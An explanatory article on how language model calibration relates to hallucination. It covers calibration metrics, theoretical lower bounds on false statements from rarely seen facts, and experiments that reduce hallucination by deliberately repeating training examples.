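# When Miscalibration Helps Language Models and When It Produces Confident Falsehoods

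## What calibration means for a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions come true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its rate of correct answers, and underconfident when it is lower.

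Language models are often close to calibrated after their first stage of training, but they still produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as true. Many of the later steps that make a model more accurate or more fluent also make it less calibrated. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, partly because they use the word "calibration" for several different properties.

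### From next-token probabilities to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To generate text, the program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

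Pretraining produces a base model by fitting it to a very large body of text. The fitting minimises the cross-entropy loss (or log loss), which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. If "tea" follows some phrase in 70% of cases and "coffee" in 30%, the average loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

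*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for why pretraining leaves a base model roughly calibrated. If the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability make up 50% of what it produces but only 40% of the data, then scaling down their probabilities by the same small factor and renormalising would lower the loss. Training that has reached a minimum therefore cannot leave such a gap. This guarantee is weak, because it concerns only a total at one threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would also satisfy it.

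Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the loss calibrates the probability that a given token comes next, and that this calibration entails nothing about whether an assertion is true.

Whoever runs the model can reshape its probabilities before drawing from them. The usual means is temperature, a number $T$ that divides the scores:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

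At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the tea and coffee probabilities go from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.84 and 0.16, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.60 and 0.40. As $T$ approaches zero the program always picks the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Truncation, a second tool, removes low-probability tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1.0, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek documents 0.6 for its web chat. Neither tool changes the model's parameters, but a perfectly calibrated model sampled at 0.6 still produces text whose frequencies differ from the model's probabilities.

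Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually includes instruction tuning, on examples of requests with good responses; preference training, which makes the responses that raters prefer more likely; and reinforcement learning, which does the same for responses that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. A common objective trades the reward $r$ against distance from the starting model, and its ideal solution has a compact form:

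$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is a response, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Post-training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The formula does not require the resulting probabilities to match how often anything occurs, in text or in the world.

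### Three kinds of calibration

Confidence calibration compares a model's confidence in its answers with the share of those answers that are correct. Among answers given with confidence $q$, a fraction $q$ should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

This is the forecaster's kind, and the one that matters to a person deciding whether to believe an answer.

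Generative calibration compares how often a model produces a kind of text with how often that kind occurs in the data it learned from. Kalai and Vempala define it over pieces of information. A model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the pieces it produces with probability $z$ each make up, on average, a fraction $z$ of naturally occurring language. If a model produces each of ten statements one time in a hundred, the condition holds as long as the ten together make up a tenth of the data, even when one statement accounts for the whole tenth and the other nine never occur. Kalai and Vempala use this difference between average and individual frequencies to derive a lower bound on hallucination, which the next section covers. They measure miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the corresponding averages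 in the data. They concede that this may be intractable to compute for real models, because any fact has exponentially many wordings.

One reason not to define calibration at the level of tokens is that old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated at that level but wrote mostly gibberish.

Entropy calibration compares a model's uncertainty over its own text with its average loss on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the idea, and Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, write it as

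$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}[-\log p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log p(y)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. Cao and colleagues derive the condition from ordinary calibration by replacing the right-or-wrong score with the log loss. Suppose humans write "the" 90% of the time in some position and "a" 10%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 has an entropy of 0.50 and a loss of 0.36, so it is more uncertain than its loss justifies. A model that gives 0.97 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.13 and a loss of 0.38, so it is overconfident. Over long passages, too much entropy makes text incoherent and too little makes it repetitive. Braverman and colleagues found that the entropy of OpenAI's early GPT-2 model was far too high. Its perplexity (the exponential of these quantities, roughly the number of plausible next words) was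 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on text it generated, because its uncertainty grew as it wrote.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If 70% of written sources on a question repeat a popular misconception, a model with perfect generative calibration repeats it 70% of the time. It would be a mistake to read that 70% as confidence that the answer is true, because the misconception is always false. Conversely, a post-trained model might give the same answer every time it is asked a particular question, add "I am 70% sure", and be right on 70% of the questions where it says this. Its stated confidence is calibrated, but it lacks generative calibration because it never gives the minority answers found in the data.

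*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts miscalibration into its own four facets and describes a similar split within one model. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat that figure correctly if asked, but the probabilities it uses to sample heads and tails do not match the figure.

Entropy calibration is lax in another way. The form that Cao and colleagues study only requires two averages to be equal, so a model can pass even if it is too certain on half its prompts and too uncertain on the rest. In the extreme case, a model that gives every string of a fixed length the same probability has exact generative calibration and exact entropy calibration, even though it produces random text.

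Applying evidence about one kind of calibration to another therefore requires an argument. The most widely reproduced plot in this literature shows the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Kalai and Vempala reprint it with a note that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration.

### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence calibration needs a number for confidence, and there is no single place to find it.

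The most direct source of a model's confidence is its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, one can use the probability of the letter "B" as the confidence in that answer. For a longer answer of $n$ tokens, one multiplies the token probabilities and usually takes the $n$-th root of the product, because otherwise long answers would get low scores just for being long.

The probability a model gives to a single string can understate its confidence in an answer, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model gives "George Eliot" a probability of 0.40, "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) 0.25, "It was George Eliot" 0.20 and "Emily Brontë" 0.15. The correct author has 0.85 of the probability, but no single string has more than 0.40 because that probability is split among three wordings. Measuring the model's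 confidence in the answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing, and for open-ended text nobody can list them all.

Sampling can measure confidence without a fixed list of answers. The model answers the same question twenty times, the answers are grouped by meaning, and the largest group's share is the confidence. If seventeen of the twenty answers are "Eliot", the confidence is 0.85. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. The method needs many runs and some way to judge whether answers mean the same thing. Its result also depends on the temperature, since greedy decoding produces the same answer all twenty times, whatever the question. A model can also reach a confidence of 1 by repeating the same mistake in every sample.

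The third way is to ask the model for a number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after preference training a stated number can be better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, though it varies with the wording of the prompt. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that has the model begin a confidence score with "0." and then averages over the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow.

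It is unsettled which signal of a model's confidence works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons: in one, stated numbers worked better than token probabilities; in another, token probabilities worked better on less common questions; and in a third, agreement among samples worked better than stated numbers. The paper also finds that the best signal can change with the measuring procedure, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the name of the signal used.

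### Scoring confidence

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

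$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 are right, all the answers fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Each right answer has a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong answer has a squared error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the Brier score, which is the average over all 100 answers, is 0.28.

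If the model instead attaches 60% confidence to every answer, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.24. The model is now calibrated, but its answers are the same and its confidence is as uninformative as before, because it gives no hint which 40 are wrong. It is like a forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list among the weaknesses of ECE that a model can push it to zero by predicting its overall accuracy on every question. The value also depends on how the bins are drawn. And because ECE uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This matters because commercial models can be both. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that they are overconfident on average and underconfident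 on the easiest tasks.

A model can equally be accurate and miscalibrated. One that gets 95 of 100 right while reporting 70% has an ECE of 0.25, worse than the overconfident model above. Yet its Brier score is 0.11, far better. The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, and a decomposition that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) takes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

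The calibration term is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, and is largest when the model is right half the time. For the 80% model, calibration is 0.04, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.24.

The uncertainty term can make scores misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline of 0.1875 despite reasonable accuracy. A guesser who picks among four options and reports 25% confidence each time would get that baseline score. But the calibrated model with 60% accuracy in the example above scores 0.24, which is also worse than the baseline, so a score above 0.1875 does not by itself show poor calibration. A score above 0.25,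 such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, does show it, because no calibrated model can exceed 0.25.

Developers rarely publish calibration measurements for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Discrimination, and what rescaling leaves alone

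The flat 60% model lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

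Suppose a model again gets 60 of 100 right, but reports 90% confidence on fifty answers, 45 of them right, and 30% on the other fifty, 15 of them right. It is calibrated, like the flat model, and its AUROC is 0.81. Squaring the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 would for a yes-or-no question, sharpens these confidences from 90% to 99% and from 30% to 16%.

| Confidence reported | Right out of 100 | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
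|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all | 60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 95 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on half, 16% on half | 60 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Real signals come apart in the same way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a signal read from the model's internal activations. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, statistically indistinguishable. Agreement among samples nonetheless had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. (The pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal.)

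The last two rows of the table differ only by a rescaling, which made calibration much worse. It didn't change the ranking or the number of right answers, because no rescaling that preserves order can change them. Temperature also preserves order when it rescales the probabilities within a single next-token distribution, so the most probable token stays the most probable at every setting.

Changing the temperature can reorder a model's confidence across questions, which can change AUROC. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as invariant to temperature, which is true for a yes-or-no confidence but not in general. For example, one question might have two options with probability 0.5 each, and another might have a leading option at 0.4 and six more at 0.1 each. At $T = 1$ the model is more confident on the first question. At $T = 0.5$ its confidence stays at 0.5 on the first question and rises to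 0.73 on the second.

If rescaling cannot change which token is most probable, this kind of miscalibration cannot by itself make a greedy answer better or worse. It can affect accuracy only where something uses the values of the probabilities, not just their order.

Sampling temperature changes how often a model gives each answer. With two possible answers, each with one wording, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of drawing the right answer from 0.7 to 0.84, or lowers it from 0.3 to 0.16. It can also change which answer is most frequent when an answer's probability is split across several wordings. Suppose one answer has a single wording with probability 0.4 and another has three wordings with probability 0.2 each. The second answer comes up in 60% of draws at $T = 1$ but only 43% at $T = 0.5$.

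A model's probabilities can also affect training, when developers train that model or another one on text sampled from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated model passes its confident errors on to the next round of training.

Calibration also matters when a model's confidence determines whether it answers. Suppose an operator wants an answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, and otherwise prefers "I don't know". Two models have the same answers to 100 questions, 60 of them correct. The one that reports 80% confidence on every question answers them all and gets 40 wrong, while the one that reports 60% abstains on all of them.

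## Why a calibrated base model still states falsehoods

A base model trained as well as possible on an error-free corpus will still state falsehoods. For some kinds of fact, one can estimate how many by counting how often each fact appears in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind. Later researchers generalised it, tested it, and asked whether a miscalibrated model can avoid it.

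### Facts that appear only once

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. No rule connects that sentence to the rest of the corpus. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule and get new cases right.

In this setting, the corpus consists of $n$ documents drawn independently from a fixed source, and each document states at most one fact. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that is missing from the corpus. It can't be observed directly, but the singleton rate (the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once in the corpus) estimates it well. If one document is removed at random, its fact is new to the remaining $n-1$ exactly when that fact appeared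 only once. So the singleton rate estimates how often a document from this source states a fact that is new to a corpus of about this size. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the source, which is the missing mass. Those statements include the missing truths and also every plausible falsehood, and nothing in the corpus separates the two groups. The falsehoods are far more numerous, so almost all of the probability lands on them. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

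$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Miscalibration here is the generative measure from the previous section. The bound's last term is 0.002 for ten million documents. The term before it is tiny for lunches, where falsehoods might outnumber facts a million to one. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of its statements on the subject. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the same term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is nearly useless.

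The bound cannot be raised much in general, because a simple algorithm comes close to meeting it. The algorithm memorises the corpus, splits a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among all unseen statements, and splits the rest evenly among the statements it has seen. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that it would be a very poor language model.

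### Generating is harder than judging

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes a more general argument. It starts by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with one that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid.

Split the set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid statements, and the model's own distribution is $\hat p$. The judging task works like this. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from $p$; on tails, pick one of the errors in $E$ at random, each equally likely. The classifier has to tell which happened. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and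 rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be how often this "is it valid?" classifier is wrong, and let $\text{err}$ be how often the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of statements that the classifier accepts. The quantity $\delta$ compares how often the model generates statements from $A$ with how often the training distribution does. It measures generative miscalibration at a single threshold.

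The proof is short enough to give in full. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement.

The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so each one adds more than $1/|E|$ to $\text{err}$, the model's rate of generating errors. The judging task draws the same error with a probability of only $1/(2|E|)$, so accepting it adds only that much to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

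Now suppose the valid statements that the classifier rejects make up a share $m$ of the training distribution. They add $m/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must place at least $m - \delta$ of its probability on rejected statements. Very little of that, at most $|V|/|E|$, can be on valid statements, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. That leaves at least $m - \delta - |V|/|E|$ on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

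For example, if a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 possible errors. Suppose a model has memorised 800 of the birthdays and gives them 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people, so each guess has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore accepts the 800 memorised statements and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements, so it is wrong in 10% of trials. Since the memorised statements make up 80% of both distributions, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is 0.200 − 0.003 = 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.199.

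The same reduction yields a sharper version of the singleton result, with questions and abstention included. Each question has a list of possible answers, and chance picks one of them as correct, independently of every other question. The training text answers each question with some fixed probability and otherwise abstains, and abstaining always counts as valid. With $N$ training examples, a singleton rate $\text{sr}$ that ignores abstentions, and $|E_c|$ wrong answers to question $c$, any learning algorithm satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

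$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the fact that training data contain no information about the answer to a question they never answer. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training, so any classifier will be wrong on such questions half the time on average. These errors add half the missing mass to the classifier's expected error rate, where the missing mass is the probability of drawing a question that the training data never answer. Doubling this amount gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

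For birthdays, the second term is now 2/364, or about 0.005, down from 0.82 in the older bound. The third term is also about 0.005 for a billion training examples. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model with $\delta$ near zero should get at least about 19% of them wrong. This guarantee requires a lot of data. With only ten thousand examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

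### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The previous section gave the intuition that a gap between $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ leaves an easy improvement for training to find. The exact version is just as simple. Multiply the model's probability for every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$ and renormalise. The log loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log s$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of that slope is $\delta$. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, write out the calculation. In the earlier example of 50% against 40%, the slope is 0.10, and shrinking the probabilities of the statements in $A$ by a third lowers the loss by 0.02. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, and so is $\delta$.

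This assumes a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems safe for a large network.

A $\delta$ of zero does not produce errors by itself, because calibration forces a model into error only where it cannot tell truth from falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo describe a model that draws evenly from all valid statements. Its $\delta$ is zero, and it never errs because it separates valid statements from invalid ones perfectly, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is also zero.

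### An unknown birthday and three models

Suppose three models are asked for the birthdays of many people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. Suppose also that the true dates fall evenly over the year, leaving out 29 February, and that the source always answers with a date. The first model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, the second always answers "I don't know", and the third always answers "3 July".

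| Model | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads over 365 dates | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | none | 0 |
| Always "3 July" | 0.997 | none | 0.997 |

The spreading model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so its classifier rejects every date, $A$ is empty and $\delta$ is zero. The model has perfect generative calibration and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

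The abstaining model is as miscalibrated as a model can be, because it puts all its probability on a response that the source never gives to these questions, but it makes no errors. The "3 July" model is almost as miscalibrated, since the source gives that date for only one person in 365, and it is wrong exactly as often as the spreading model. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for the abstaining model or the "3 July" model, because subtracting $\delta$ takes the bound below zero.

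So the size of $\delta$ does not show whether miscalibration is helpful or harmful. A large $\delta$ allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one, because the error rate also depends on where the model moves probability. One of the miscalibrated models moved it from invented dates to a valid response, and the other moved it from many invented dates to a single invented date.

Log loss also doesn't distinguish between the model that always abstains and the one that always gives the same false date. On these questions, the model that spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 dates has an average loss of log 365, or about 5.9. A model that gives the right date zero probability has infinite loss, so suppose that the other two models each give 99% to their usual response and split the remaining 1% evenly among the dates they otherwise ignore. Both then have a loss of about 10.5. Pretraining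 therefore pushes a model towards spreading its guesses, and away from abstaining about as strongly as from giving a fixed false answer.

The two models differ in confidence calibration. The spreading model gives each answer a probability of 0.3% and is right 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated in this sense too. The "3 July" model has a confidence of 100% and is also right 0.3% of the time, so it is about as overconfident as a model can be. But a user who asks the spreading model once sees a single date, say "14 March", stated without its probability and as flatly as the other model's "3 July". A model can therefore be calibrated in both senses and still produce what a reader would call a confident falsehood.

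The escape in this example came entirely from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here $C$ is the number of choices and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate achievable by any classifier built from the model family. The bound does not depend on $\delta$. For an unknown birthday, $C$ is 365 and $\text{opt}$ is about one half, so the bound is 0.997. If a model has to name a date, redistributing its probabilities among the dates will not make it more accurate.

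### Why a good model "should be poorly calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues write in the *Nature* paper that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated", a remark that is easy to misread. It follows from the bound, because if $\text{err}$ is near zero on questions where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is large, then $\delta$ must be large.

The remark concerns generative calibration and would be absurd as advice about confidence. It means that a good model should not invent birthdays at the rate at which its source states them. The abstaining model meets this condition, but so does the "3 July" model, which nobody would want. The condition is necessary for avoiding errors, but meeting it doesn't make a model good. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues treat overconfidence as a fault and propose open-rubric scoring, in which a model is told the penalty for a wrong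 answer in advance.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues against using confidence calibration as a measure of hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports a calibration error that its makers call loosely indicative of hallucination. But a model has no calibration error if it gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time.

Putting more abstentions into the training text does not fix a base model. Suppose half of the answers to questions about obscure birthdays in the source are "I don't know." The supplement's calibrated model also abstains half the time, but it invents a date the other half and is wrong on 49.9% of the questions. Human writers abstain when they don't know something, whereas a model would need to abstain when the fact is missing from its own corpus, and it cannot learn from other people's text which facts are missing.

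Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask directly whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Their answer depends on a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that the model puts on statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, with $K$ the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{hallucination rate}] \;\geq\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

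This argument does not involve calibration. If a model scatters its probability over many unseen statements, as the spreading model does, nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates the probability on one, as the "3 July" model does, that one is almost certainly false too, because nothing in the data points to the right one. The only models that never hallucinate in this setting are those that never go beyond their data. One example is a model that repeats random training sentences, which is useless for most purposes. In the example of the 1,000 people, it would recite the 800 birthdays it has seen, and its $\delta$ would be 0.2, just enough to reduce the bound to zero.

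Das and Srivastava checked the relation on a toy problem. They trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it, then had people and four language models judge whether the generated text could be a review. For every judge, the failure rate closely tracked the rate of new text. This is some evidence that the relation holds when the theorem's assumptions fail, though text that cannot pass for a review is not quite a false statement. They also point out that feedback on outputs, which the theorem leaves out, might reduce hallucination without stopping a model from saying new things.

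### Making a model less calibrated on purpose

The bound suggests testing whether a model hallucinates less when it is made less calibrated and the singleton rate is held fixed. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating some of the training examples (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026).

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models trained on film facts from IMDb, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it, so it can easily join the first half of one record to the second half of another. To vary the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and sampled 10,000 training statements. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

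In the unmodified models, miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and more miscalibration went with more hallucination, although the bound might seem to imply the opposite. The researchers then held the singleton rate fixed and added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring tokens in selected training statements. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of a corpus of 5,000, raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was largest where singletons were common. Adding a count for every statement in the corpus changed nothing, since doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities the same.

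In their second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes each of the pretrained models T5 and GPT-2 on made-up biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. T5 is an encoder-decoder, with separate components for reading input and writing output, while GPT-2 is decoder-only and uses one component for both. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The hallucination rate measures false statements when the model writes biographies freely, and inaccuracy measures wrong completions when the model is given a person's name and must supply one attribute.

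The main result comes from T5-Small, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. Miao and Kearns trained the model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Inaccuracy dipped slightly, then returned to about its previous level.

Miao and Kearns describe the repeated examples as reducing hallucination without harming accuracy, which is true compared with accuracy when the examples were introduced. When normal training continued without them, inaccuracy kept falling slowly, though hallucination stayed higher. The repeated examples therefore reduced hallucination but also prevented some further learning, as Miao and Kearns plainly acknowledge.

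The timing of repetition had opposite effects on the two architectures. In both T5 models, repeating examples at the start left the final hallucination rate unchanged and lowered overall error by 1 to 3%. In both GPT-2 models, repetition at the start cut hallucination by 8 to 10%, and repetition at the end made it worse. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any model. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how the two architectures process text, but they didn't test this. The result is a problem for anyone hoping to use the method, because the gains were small in GPT-2, which is decoder-only like most of today's large language models.

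Miao and Kearns report a significant reduction in six of eight configurations. They judge that repeating 15% of the examples five times each gives the best balance between the reduction and the compute used. Their largest reduction, 62%, took two and a half times the normal compute.

Their explanation is that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it samples less often from the uncertain tail, where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. In the birthday example, probability moves from unseen statements to memorised true ones. This reduces false statements because the training data are true. Repeating falsehoods would presumably also raise miscalibration, but it would increase false statements.

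A lower hallucination rate in free writing also needs cautious interpretation, because a model can achieve it by writing more often about the people whose biographies it saw repeatedly. A model cannot do that when it has to answer a question about a particular person, and accuracy on such questions did not improve beyond its earlier level. Miao and Kearns raise a version of this worry, comparing the risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge everywhere after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

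Miao and Kearns tested only structured facts about films and invented people. They chose the repeated examples at random and only conjecture that repeating the singletons would work better. They also note that developers usually remove duplicates from training data to help models generalise, and that heavy repetition might damage skills that depend on rules, such as adding 17 and 38. The strength of the relation between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination varied a good deal between models, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

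### Validity against breadth

A similar tension appears in a separate line of theory that does not use probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

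"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that, for any countable list of candidate languages, an algorithm that sees examples from a language chosen by an adversary can eventually generate only new, valid strings from it. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that identifying the adversary's language is usually impossible. Early on, the algorithm generates too broadly and produces invalid strings. Later it keeps narrowing its range, and it may end up using only a small part of the language.

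An example adapted from one of their proofs shows why. Suppose that the hidden language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards, and that the adversary has revealed everything from −5 to 40. An algorithm can safely produce 41, 42, 43 and so on, since these are valid in every case that fits the evidence, but it cannot determine whether −6 is valid. If the language starts at −5, −6 is invalid. If the language contains all the integers, an algorithm that never goes below the lowest number revealed so far will always omit valid ones. More data doesn't resolve this, because the same uncertainty recurs at −7 and every number below it.

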